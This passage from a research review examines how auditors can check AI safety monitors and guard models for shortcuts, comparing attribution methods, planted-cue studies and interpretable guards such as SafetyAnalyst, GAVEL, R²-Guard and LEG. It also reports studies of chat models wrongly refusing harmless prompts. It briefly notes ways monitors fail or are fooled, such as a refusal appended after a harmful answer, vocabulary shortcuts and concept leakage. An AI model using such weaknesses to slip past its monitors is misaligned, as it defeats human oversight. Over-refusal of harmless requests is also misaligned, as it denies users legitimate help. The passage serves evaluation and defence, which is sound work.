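All these methods recover a model's behaviour exactly if the model is linear. Attribution from a linear probe to its inputs is therefore exact, whether those inputs are activations or SAE features. Fomin's feature contributions, before they are weighted by retention, are an example. Attribution to the words of the prompt isn't guaranteed to be exact, because the language model that turns words into activations is far from linear.

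Gradients are also reliable for very small changes, but that is little use for auditing a text monitor, since words can't change by tiny amounts. More generally, the theorem need not apply if the user knows enough about the model to rule out the troublesome cases. Knowing only that the output can't change faster than some fixed rate isn't enough.

The theorem also doesn't formally cover words that are either present or absent, such as those of monitors A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues state it for continuous features and say the proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values. The two monitors show the same kind of failure in a case small enough to check by hand.

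The alternative they recommend is to query the model repeatedly. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, the user tries many values of the feature and looks for a change. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the chance of detecting a dependence with n random trials is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never accuses a model that ignores the feature. In their example, L is 1 and the user wants to detect a change of 1% in the output when features vary by 5%. With ten features at once, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations. With one feature, by the formula, it takes five.

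An auditor can check whether a verdict on one prompt depends on the word "kill" with two evaluations, one with the word and one without it. The counterfactual tests in the earlier sections work this way. They need many evaluations only when the auditor doesn't know which words to try, or when the cue is a combination of words, because a prompt of 30 words has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. In those cases, a rough guide to the important words would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong.

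### Cues the auditor already knows

To measure how well attribution shows what a model responds to, researchers plant a cue in the training data, so that they know what the model has learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with image classifiers that estimated age from X-rays of hands, graded X-rays of knees, or identified dog breeds. They added one of three cues to every training image of one class: a small text tag such as a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

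They then checked what each model had learned by adding the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If this moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class, they counted the model as relying on the cue. If it moved fewer than 10% for every cue and every class, they counted the model as clean. The study's ground truth therefore comes from a counterfactual test that doesn't use heatmaps.

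Three measures compare heatmaps using a similarity score, where 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for integrated gradients with the text tag. An "ideal" heatmap marks only the tag.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | reliant model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
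| False alarm | clean and reliant models on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, second version | clean model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Cause for concern | clean and reliant models on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row applies to someone who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images. The heatmaps mark the tag fairly well, and the results for stripes were similar. All the attribution methods worked poorly for the blurred background, which has no clear outline to highlight.

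The false-alarm rows are more troubling for an audit. On the dog images, the heatmaps had a similarity to the ideal of 0.79 when the model relied on the tag and 0.77 when it ignored the tag. Anyone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. The equivalent in a text audit would be a heatmap that highlights "kill" whether or not the word affects the monitor's verdict.

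### Cues nobody has thought of

The bottom row of the table covers the case where the auditor doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if models that rely on the tag and clean models produce similar heatmaps on such images, nothing will alert the auditor, so they conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. That is plausible, but the numbers alone don't establish it. A similarity of 0.35–0.39 is weak by their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the heatmaps of two clean models differ from each other.

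Their study of 200 people is more direct evidence. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and didn't tell the other. These are the median ratings for models that did rely on a cue:

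| Explanation shown | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Among people who hadn't heard about cues, no explanation led to a clear rejection of the faulty models, though heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful, lowering the median from 4 to 3. Among people warned about cues, only the group that saw scores for named concepts, which could include the cue itself, rejected the models. The median for the heatmap group still didn't fall below 3.

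The study used SmoothGrad, so it is only indirect evidence about SHAP or integrated gradients. Its participants also judged pictures of dogs rather than text. A highlighted word might be easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of an image, or people might find it natural that a safety monitor reacts to "kill" and not question it.

### A reply to the pessimistic result

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In their toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, nearly as high as the 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. A similarity score that can't identify noise is a poor basis for judging explanations, whether the result is favorable or unfavorable.

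They ask instead whether a trained classifier can tell from a heatmap whether the model that produced it relied on a particular cue. For each cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each kind. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the heatmaps contain no usable information.

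With integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was 72–83% on one dataset of simple shapes and 99–100% on another. On the second dataset, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when the image didn't contain the cue and didn't belong to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could have used, so the heatmaps evidently contained information about the shortcut that people can't see.

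This weakens the claim that attributions contain no information about an unknown cue, but it doesn't give an auditor a method. The classifier learned from 140 models already known to rely on the cue or not, and the cue was unknown only in that it was missing from some of the images. To do the same for a guard, an auditor would have to train dozens of guards with the shortcut and dozens without it. An auditor who could do that would already know the shortcut and could test for it directly.

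### Planted words in text classifiers

Text may suit attribution better than images, since words are natural units and many known shortcuts are words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted nonsense words that didn't occur in the original data in two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In the second, that word determined the label only if another planted word was also present. In the third, the order of two planted words determined the label.

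The researchers added such examples to the training data, making it 20% larger, and trained BERT and an older kind of network on the mixture. These models were all at least 99.7% accurate on test texts in which only the cue predicted the label, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. The planted words therefore determined the verdict in these tests, and a faithful method should have ranked them at the top.

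*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a summary of the same work, reports that single words were easy to find but pairs were much harder. The table shows the share of the top two words that belonged to the planted pair, for BERT on short film reviews with the order-dependent cue.

| Method | Share of top two words that were planted |
|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
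| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 |

The best method, also among the simplest, scores each token by the length of its gradient, which doesn't show whether the word pushes the verdict up or down. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the token's vector, does show the direction, but it performed worst. In one review, the first method gave the name "Eastwood" the highest score of all the words, and the second gave it the lowest.

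Even replacing LIME's mask token with a different one noticeably changed some results, and a method that worked for one kind of network could fail for the other. The researchers didn't include SHAP, so their results don't show whether it can find planted words.

These results are much more encouraging than the ones on images, but the test was narrower. Bastings and colleagues measured how high the planted words rank in models that use them, but not how high they rank in models that ignore them, which is where the image methods did badly. An invented word at the top of a list would also look odd to any reader. "What" and "how", which Tasawong and colleagues found among the strongest signs of safety in WildGuard's training data, would be much easier to overlook.

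### Disagreement about a toxicity classifier

In an audit of a real monitor, nobody knows in advance which words matter, so the auditor can't check which attribution method is right. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, faced this problem when they applied both SHAP and integrated gradients to a toxic-comment classifier. They trained the classifier, a variant of BERT called RoBERTa, on 20,000 public comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 more.

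The classifier was 94% accurate, but one that labeled every comment non-toxic would have been 92% accurate, because only 316 of the test comments were toxic. Its F1 score on the toxic class was 0.62.

SHAP concentrated its scores on a few explicit words, such as insults. On comments the classifier wrongly flagged, it occasionally singled out one swear word or political term. Integrated gradients spread its scores over many more words. For one harmless comment, its highest-scoring tokens included "away", "war", "to" and "firms".

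Dhara and Sheth read this as a trade-off, with SHAP giving clearer explanations and integrated gradients capturing more context. But both methods were describing the same classifier, and removing the swear word either changes its verdict or doesn't. SHAP's explanation implies that the classifier uses a vocabulary shortcut, while the one from integrated gradients implies something more complicated. The researchers compared the explanations by reading them, which doesn't show which is right. Deleting the highlighted word from such comments, and a random word as a control, would have shown whether the single-word explanation was correct.

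Agreement between attribution methods does not show that their scores reliably predict the effect of deleting a word. SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same scores for monitor A, and both were misleading about the effect of deleting "kill".

### Testing attribution against interventions

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with measured effects. They scored SAE features instead of words. Using the language model GPT-2 Small and a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they trained probes on the SAE features to predict the sentiment. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a single-gradient method to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

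They then intervened on 116 features, one at a time, and measured how this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For a probe with one hidden layer, the rankings from the three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Their scores did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful".

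The SHAP scores describe the probe's output, while the interventions measure the language model's next word, so a mismatch between them doesn't establish that SHAP explained the probe badly. Palit and colleagues found that a toxicity probe and the next token can depend on largely separate features, and the same could be true here. For the other probe, which is linear, SHAP is exact by construction, but its scores still didn't predict the direction of the effects.

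Such a mismatch would not be a fault in a monitoring probe, but it matters when an auditor applies attribution to a diagnostic probe and then draws conclusions about the guard. The correlations of up to 0.80 are also a reason not to treat agreement between methods as confirmation.

In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits with a known effect and tested whether SHAP could identify the features whose activation had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, but only 0.52, close to chance, when they deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

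In guards too, word scores can't directly show the effect of something missing from the text. A question mark is the strongest sign of safety in WildGuard's training data. If WildGuard flags a harmless command partly because it has no question mark, the explanation can't score the missing mark and will divide responsibility for the flag among the words that are present.

### Using the scores to choose tests

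The evidence is consistent with using attribution only to pick candidate words, then testing separately whether those words matter. Pu, Cheng and colleagues used it this way in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) to find harmless prompts that chat models wrongly refuse. For each of 25 models, they trained a small classifier to imitate the model's refusals. They then scored words by applying integrated gradients to the classifier, and divided each score by the word's frequency in English so that common words wouldn't dominate.

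GPT-4o-mini then wrote new, harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring words, and the researchers sent the prompts to the original model. The whole process produced 450,000 prompts. "Sneak" was among the words that often triggered refusals in the Qwen and Gemma models.

This procedure tolerates a lot of error in the attribution because the refusal rates come from the model under test. If the imitation is poor or integrated gradients picks the wrong word, the test wastes some queries but can't produce a false finding about the model. Comparing the attributed words with words chosen only by how well they predict refusal, such as the list that Tasawong and colleagues compiled for WildGuard, would show whether the gradients add anything.

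Deletion can also be used to check a whole set of highlighted words at once. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to highlight the parts of a conversation that led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer. They then deleted up to 15% of the user's words from conversations that an existing guard had flagged, and counted how often the guard changed its verdict to safe.

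| Words deleted | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by MTAG-Probe | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Random | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| From a fixed list of risk-related words | 7.2% | 7.0% |

The random deletions are an essential control because removing 15% of a text at random already changed about one verdict in six. Deleting the highlighted words had a much larger effect on both guards, so MTAG-Probe identified words that mattered to the verdicts without access to the guards' internals. Deleting words from the fixed list had less effect than random deletion, which is some evidence that these verdicts didn't depend mainly on alarming vocabulary.

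But the deletions don't show that the guards were responding to harm. As with the probes tested on prompts with words removed, a changed verdict reveals a shortcut only if the deleted words were a surface cue rather than the harmful content itself.

Subramanian and colleagues also compared methods for finding the turns that mattered in a conversation. They used a smaller set where replacing the turn had measurably reduced the harm. On a ranking measure, MTAG-Probe scored 91.5 out of 100, gradient × input 83.1 and integrated gradients 76.0. But gradient × input had been far worse than integrated gradients at finding planted pairs of words in BERT. An auditor therefore can't choose a method from published rankings, and has to plant a cue in a model like the one being audited or test the turns or words that several methods rank highly.

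Filippova and Ebert propose running attribution on many prompts and adding up the scores, which gives a list of words that repeatedly rank near the top. The auditor can add each word to matched harmless prompts, remove it from harmful ones, and report how many verdicts change. If none of the twenty highest-scoring words changes any verdicts, the monitor doesn't depend on those words in those prompts. It could still depend on the twenty-first word, on the order of two other words, or on whether the prompt is phrased as a command.

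## Monitors built from named concepts, rules or highlighted evidence

SHAP and integrated gradients explain a monitor after the fact, so an auditor has to check whether the explanation is right. The alternative is to build a monitor whose verdict comes from parts that people can read. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be the same function, and nobody would need the opaque model. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader can't tell where. A model simple enough to read avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

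Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model fitted to the scores can use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, and anyone can see what the rules depend on by reading them.

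Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. This claim is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age. A prompt has no such columns, so a guard must first turn the text into meaningful features. All the guards discussed below use a neural network for this step. Rudin's argument therefore covers only their last stage, which turns the features into a verdict.

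### A concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the standard two-stage design. The first stage predicts a set of named concepts from the input, and the second predicts the label from those concepts alone. In an invented guard with three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, the second stage could be a weighted sum:

score = 3 · (the target is a person or animal) + 1 · (asks for a method) − 2 · (states a protective purpose)

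The guard flags any prompt that scores above 2.5. For "How do I kill a Python process?", the first stage gives 0.7, 1 and 0, which produce a score of 3.1, so the guard flags it. The auditor can see that the 0.7 is wrong, perhaps because a python is also a snake. Changing it to 0 lowers the score to 1, so the prompt passes.

"How do I kill the rats in my attic?" gets concept values of 1, 1 and 0, for a score of 4. This time the values are right. If the policy allows pest control, the mistake is in the second stage, which treats people and animals alike. An opaque guard would have produced two false positives without showing that they need different repairs.

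*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes how a person can intervene in such a model by correcting a predicted concept or by editing the input so that the concept itself changes. In an audit, correcting the prediction tests only the second stage, which maps concepts to a verdict. Editing the input also tests whether the detector's prediction changes with the concept, so it is the kind of counterfactual test that opaque guards need.

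Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* that the second stage, too, often remains opaque, or that developers simplify it and lose accuracy. They train a small set of decision trees to imitate the second stage and report that the trees perform competitively with the original. By Rudin's argument, the trees are a fully faithful explanation only if the developer deploys them in place of the original.

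### Concept leakage

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a detector for "mentions a weapon" gives 0.9 when a prompt that mentions a weapon is a command and 0.7 when it is a question. If scores above 0.5 count as a yes, the detector is always right. The monitor's second stage multiplies the score by 10, subtracts 8, and flags the prompt if the result is above zero. It flags "Explain how bomb disposal works" (10 × 0.9 − 8 = 1) but passes "How do I build a bomb?" (10 × 0.7 − 8 = −1). The record shows "weapon: yes" for both, but the verdict depends on whether the prompt is a question.

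Training can lead the first stage to put extra information about the label into its concept scores. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares two ways to train the stages. In joint training, one objective covers both the concepts and the label, so it rewards any detail in the first stage's scores that helps the second stage predict the label. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept values instead of predicted probabilities, so it can't learn to exploit the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. It still receives probabilities when in use, however, and that difference could change the prediction in a borderline case.

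Rounding each score to 0 or 1 closes this channel but also discards information about the detector's uncertainty. It doesn't help when the detector itself relies on a surface cue. If the weapon detector outputs 1 for any sentence containing "shoot", the second stage will receive a 1 for a sentence about a film shoot. A concept's name may not match what its detector responds to, so the auditor has to test each detector much as they would test a guard.

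*Concept Bottleneck Models* concludes that a model's accuracy on its concepts and final outputs is not enough to predict how well correcting the concepts will work. In an experiment on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values cut the average error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But models with similar accuracy on both the concepts and the grades benefited by different amounts.

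A simple check for leakage is to replace all the predicted concepts with their true values. If the verdicts become less accurate, the monitor was relying on other information in the scores. The corrections must not depend on the label. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests an image classifier that receives only a caption of each image. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes it most often got wrong. But the added concept was the top-ranked one for the correct class, which comes close to giving the classifier the answer. Adding the top concept for a wrong class would have been a useful control.

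### Adding up harms and benefits

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a guard whose verdict comes entirely from a readable record. Two fine-tuned Llama models list who might be affected if a chatbot complied with a prompt, which actions could harm or benefit them, and what effects would follow. Each effect has a likelihood, an extent and a label for whether it is immediate. A separate formula then adds up the effects:

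harmfulness = sum over all effects of γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(extent) · W(immediacy)

Benefits count as negative, γ discounts benefits and delayed effects, and a total above zero means "unsafe". The researchers fitted the formula's 28 adjustable numbers to 500 labelled prompts.

For "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the total is −0.05, so the prompt just passes. The three largest harms, all classed as deception, contribute 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07. An operator who wants a stricter guard can calculate by hand that raising the weight for deception by 15% adds at least 0.0525 to the total, enough to flag the prompt.

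The paper also suggests raising the weight for financial loss, but the 28 numbers include weights only for types of action, not types of effect, so an operator would have to add a weight for financial loss first.

The readable record determines the verdict, but the verdict may depend on the record's length rather than its content. For harmful prompts, the guard lists an average of 15.0 affected parties, 3.9 harmful actions per party and 3.6 effects per action. For harmless prompts, the averages are 9.9, 2.9 and 3.1. Multiplying each set of averages gives roughly 211 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and 89 for a harmless one. Because the formula is a sum, a longer list tends to give a higher total regardless of its content.

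One of the paper's own experiments fits this explanation. When Li and colleagues shuffled the action categories across prompts, so that a violent act might count as defamation, F1 on the ordinary prompts in WildGuardTest fell only from 90.9 to 88.6. Shuffling the likelihoods lowered it to 82.0. Human raters considered only 54.4% of the harmful effects the guard listed plausible. Some dependence on list length is reasonable, because dangerous requests can affect more people. But if alarming words make the language models write longer lists, those words can still affect the score through the length of the list. Scoring prompts by the number of entries alone would show how much length contributes.

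Listing the identified harms makes a guard's omissions easier to spot. When the guard assessed a prompt for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants, which can be dangerous for them, it listed no physical harm to the infants. An opaque guard would have given only the wrong verdict, without showing what it had missed.

### Rules over activations

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, apply written rules to a language model's activations. They trained a small neural network to detect 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. An element counts as present if the network detects it anywhere in the conversation so far. The rules combine elements with AND and OR. The rule for phishing, for example, is

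create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

The verdict depends only on which elements are present, and the system can show the words that triggered each one. Because each element is marked only as present or absent, the rules can't use small differences in the detectors' scores.

An auditor can find some faults just by reading the rules, without running a test or knowing how the detectors work. For example, the rule against election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics". By the paper's definitions, a neutral article on how officials count votes satisfies both conditions, so the rule would flag writing about elections whether or not it is propaganda.

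The detectors are harder to check. To collect training activations for an element, the researchers gave the model short example texts and told it to "think about" the named element while revising them. A detector could partly learn to recognise that instruction, a concern that also arose with probes for deception. The detectors can't depend mainly on English words, because they were trained on English texts and GAVEL still caught 86–98% of cases in Spanish and Mandarin across four types of misuse, with at most 2% false positives.

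Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, built their rules from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of trained detectors. They trained the SAE on the first layer of a small Llama model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to study. They classed 339 of these as "junk", including one that responded to the word "here" in an opening phrase they had added to every prompt. They kept the other 134 as "rich" features with a recognisable subject.

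The best rule flags a prompt if at least eight of the 134 features are strongly active on the same word. This fully describes how the guard reaches its verdict, but it gives the reader very little idea why. Any eight features can trigger the rule, and every rich feature responds to several categories of harm. For example, 131 of the 134 respond to "illegal and dangerous activities".

The design also makes vocabulary shortcuts likely. Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that the first layer mostly captures simple properties of the text. They also chose the features without looking at harmless prompts, so a feature for crime vocabulary could be just as active on a question about crime prevention.

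### Rules with an opaque input

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) combines existing guards through logical rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe". The guards output a probability for each category of harm and another for "unsafe" itself, and the calculation uses all of them.

Take one category with probability c, an opaque "unsafe" probability u, and one rule with weight w. The method considers all four combinations of yes and no, and multiplies the likelihood of each by eʷ if it obeys the rule. Only "self-harm but not unsafe" breaks it. The output is the share of the total that belongs to the "unsafe" combinations:

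P(unsafe) = u·eʷ / ( u·eʷ + (1 − u) · ((1 − c)·eʷ + c) )

With an invented weight of 3, the formula gives these results:

| Self-harm score c | Opaque "unsafe" score u | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The readable part of R²-Guard adjusts the verdict but doesn't determine it. When the category score is 0, the output equals the opaque score, so a shortcut in the opaque score passes unchanged into the verdict. In the second row, for example, the guard flags the prompt although no named harm is present. In the last row, the self-harm score is very high, but the low opaque score keeps the output below 0.5.

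Kang and Li can reduce leakage by fitting the rule weights to simulated category scores, without any real prompts. On the two datasets they tried, this worked about as well as fitting the weights to real data. Weights fitted this way can't have picked up a surface cue, because there was no text to learn it from. Any shortcut must come from the guards that supply the scores.

### Highlighted words beside the verdict

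*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, which gives a verdict on a prompt and highlights the words that supposedly justify it. A shared network turns each word into a vector. One classifier labels each vector safe or unsafe to produce the highlights, while another combines the vectors and labels the whole prompt. The second classifier does not use the highlights, so deleting the first classifier after training would not change any verdict.

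Training the classifier and the highlighter together might make them rely on the same evidence, but doesn't guarantee it. The labels for the highlights also come from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked it why each prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe, and kept the words named in both answers only if both answers reached the correct label. This is a clever way to filter out answers that just agree with the question's premise. But LEG still learns to highlight the words GPT-4o-mini named, which may not be the words LEG's own classification depends on.

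Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring highlighted words and measuring the verdicts again. The table gives F1 for the largest version of LEG, trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Nothing masked | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |

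The researchers conclude that the explanations are faithful. The drop on Aegis2.0 is large enough to make this plausible, but they did not mask random words as a control. Random deletions changed some verdicts in Subramanian and colleagues' test, so masking random words would probably cause part of the drop too. On WildGuardMix, the guard keeps most of its performance without the top three words, so the highlights leave out much of what its verdicts depend on there.

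On the same three datasets, LEG's highlights had F1 scores of 79.6, 75.8 and 66.0, compared with 45.9, 39.9 and 21.5 for SHAP applied to a similar guard without highlights. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, and LEG had learned from such labels. If a guard relied on the word "How", a perfectly faithful explanation would highlight "How" and lose points for it. The comparison therefore shows that LEG's highlights look more sensible, but not that they are more faithful. Masking SHAP's top words in the same way would have been a fairer test.

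LEG's training also uses word counts, which raises an obvious worry about shortcuts. If a word has the label "unsafe" 90 times in the training data and "safe" 10 times, its polarisation is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. When the word has its usual label, training multiplies the loss by

1 + δ · (1 − p)^g

where δ is the polarisation, p is the probability the guard gives to the correct label, and g is a setting. When the word has the less common label, δ is 0. With g = 2 and p = 0.1, missing the "kill" in "How to kill someone?" costs 1.65 times the normal loss. Wrongly marking it in "How to kill a computer process?" costs the normal loss. A similar term applies to the label of the whole prompt.

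Islam and Surdeanu answer that the counts change only the loss, that the inputs and labels still depend on context, and that the extra penalty fades as the guard becomes confident and correct. This is true, but the loss still gives typical uses of a word more weight than the exceptions. The effect is similar to adding copies of the typical examples to the data, even though the guard needs the exceptions to learn not to rely on the word.

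Their tests on XSTest partly address the worry. Trained on WildGuardMix, the largest LEG flagged 1.6% of the safe prompts, compared with 6.4% for the same network without highlights. Trained on Aegis2.0, it flagged 22.0%, compared with 33.6%, but the middle-sized version flagged 40.0%, slightly more than the 38.8% without highlights. The training data evidently matters more than the highlights, and WildGuardMix contains harmless prompts modelled on XSTest. The researchers also trained a version without the word counts but didn't report its XSTest results, which would have tested the worry directly.

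### Accuracy, speed and coverage

None of the five papers reports a clear loss of accuracy. The table compares each monitor with opaque alternatives from the same paper. For R²-Guard, the table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

| Monitor | Measure | Score | Opaque alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst | average F1 | 81.2 | WildGuard 71.7, GPT-4 81.6 |
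| GAVEL | average AUROC | 0.99 | classifier on activations 0.97, Llama Guard 4 0.87 |
| R²-Guard | average area | 0.869 | same guards without rules 0.816 |
| LLMSymGuard | F1 | 0.786 | Llama Guard 3 1B 0.563 |
| LEG, largest version | F1 on WildGuardMix | 87.7 | WildGuard 88.9, same network without highlights 87.1 |

The comparisons make some of the monitors look better than they are. SafetyAnalyst's average weights each benchmark by its size, and about 90% of the prompts come from benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score very well. On WildGuardTest, the only benchmark with harmless prompts, WildGuard scored slightly higher than SafetyAnalyst on ordinary prompts (91.7 against 90.9) and clearly higher on adversarial ones (85.5 against 79.6).

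LLMSymGuard has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3, but it flagged 21.6% of the harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 3 flagged none. Few operators could accept a guard that blocks so many harmless requests. Flagging every prompt in that balanced test would give an F1 of 0.67, which is also higher than Llama Guard 3's.

GAVEL's result is the most impressive, but GPT-4.1 wrote both the examples that trained the detectors and the conversations that tested them. Its false-positive rate was close to zero on harmless conversations written for the test, but 8.8% on UltraChat, a separate collection. Fomin found the same kind of gap by leaving out whole datasets.

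LEG loses no accuracy because its highlights do not constrain the verdict. Its largest version takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard on the same hardware, though running SafetyAnalyst's two models in parallel would halve its time. GAVEL added less than 1% to the monitored model's time per token.

Limited coverage is a more serious problem for rule-based monitors. GAVEL's nine rules cover nine narrow kinds of misuse, and the monitor misses a harm that has no rule of its own unless that harm triggers another rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues offer a tool that uses language models to write new elements and rules. It caught 97% of cases in a test on political risk. But someone still has to read the automatically written rules, or the design loses its main advantage.

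### Changed rules and planted cues

None of the five monitors seems to have had a rule-reversal test like the ones LPG failed. Such a test would reveal little about the second stage of GAVEL or SafetyAnalyst, because if an operator changes "AND" to "OR" or raises a weight, the calculation follows the new rule exactly. LPG differs in that its output often cited a rule without following it. The more useful test for GAVEL and SafetyAnalyst is to remove one element from the conversation, for instance by turning a threat into a polite reminder, and check that only the threat detector's output changes.

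GAVEL's design also protects against one kind of planted cue. Its rules contain no NOT, and an element continues to count as present once the system has detected it. As long as the window covers the whole conversation, text added at the end can't switch off a rule that has already been triggered. A flagged harmful answer would stay flagged even if a stock refusal followed it, whereas adding a refusal sometimes fooled the guards Feng and colleagues tested. A refusal placed at the start could still alter the activations that follow it, so an auditor would have to test that case.

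The same property makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. Suppose a customer mentions a delivery address and, ten messages later, a gift card, and the assistant then suggests buying something. Together these could satisfy GAVEL's rule for shopping scams, although no scam took place. An auditor could join unrelated harmless conversations and measure how quickly the false-positive rate rises.

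Kang and Li came closest to a counterfactual test with TwinSafety, a set of paired prompts that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the user asks how to kill everyone with knives either "in Counter-Strike", a video game, or "in the village". R²-Guard scored 0.758, compared with 0.653 for the same guards without rules and 0.737 for LlamaGuard alone. The rules helped, but LlamaGuard, one of the opaque guards, separated the prompts almost as well on its own. The score also pools all the prompts, so it doesn't show how often R²-Guard ranked a harmful prompt above its harmless partner.

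LEG would be a good candidate for the test that Tasawong and colleagues ran on WildGuard, because one version of LEG learned from the same data as WildGuard. LEG's highlights have only two labels, so they couldn't reveal a reliance on words associated with "safe". A question mark that pushed the verdict towards "safe" would get the same label as a word with no influence.

GAVEL couldn't currently handle the crossed benchmark of bank accounts, because it has no elements for account types or amounts of money and its rules can't compare numbers. An operator would have to add those elements and a way to compare numbers before the auditor could test whether the monitor applies the rule.

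## Monitors that write out their reasoning

A reasoning guard writes an assessment of the case along with its verdict, so an operator who doubts a flag can read the stated grounds for it. Named concepts and highlighted words give the operator only fragments to interpret. The written assessment might have produced the verdict, or it might only accompany it. Which is true depends partly on whether the guard writes the assessment or the verdict first.

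### Reasons before the verdict or after it

GuardReasoner writes its reasons first. To train it, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples from existing datasets, each with its correct labels, and asked for the intermediate steps. GPT-4o wrote 3.6 steps per example on average. The researchers then trained Llama models of three sizes to generate the reasoning R and the labels Y from the prompt X and the response S, by minimising

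−log P(R, Y | X, S)

A second stage of training focused on hard cases. The researchers had the trained model answer each training case several times and kept the cases where some answers were right and others wrong. They then trained it to prefer a right answer, with its reasoning, to a wrong one, and gave more weight to the cases it got wrong more often. The largest version writes about 260 tokens per case, compared with 17 for a version that outputs only labels.

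In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Guard 3 on labelled conversations with critiques written by two larger models, which were also given the correct labels. The resulting monitor, ThinkGuard, outputs a verdict, then the categories of harm, then a critique that gives its reasons. An operator who only wants the verdict can stop the output early.

The researchers also tried the opposite order. The table shows results on the BeaverTails dataset after training on 15,000 examples. Macro F1 gives every category of harm equal weight.

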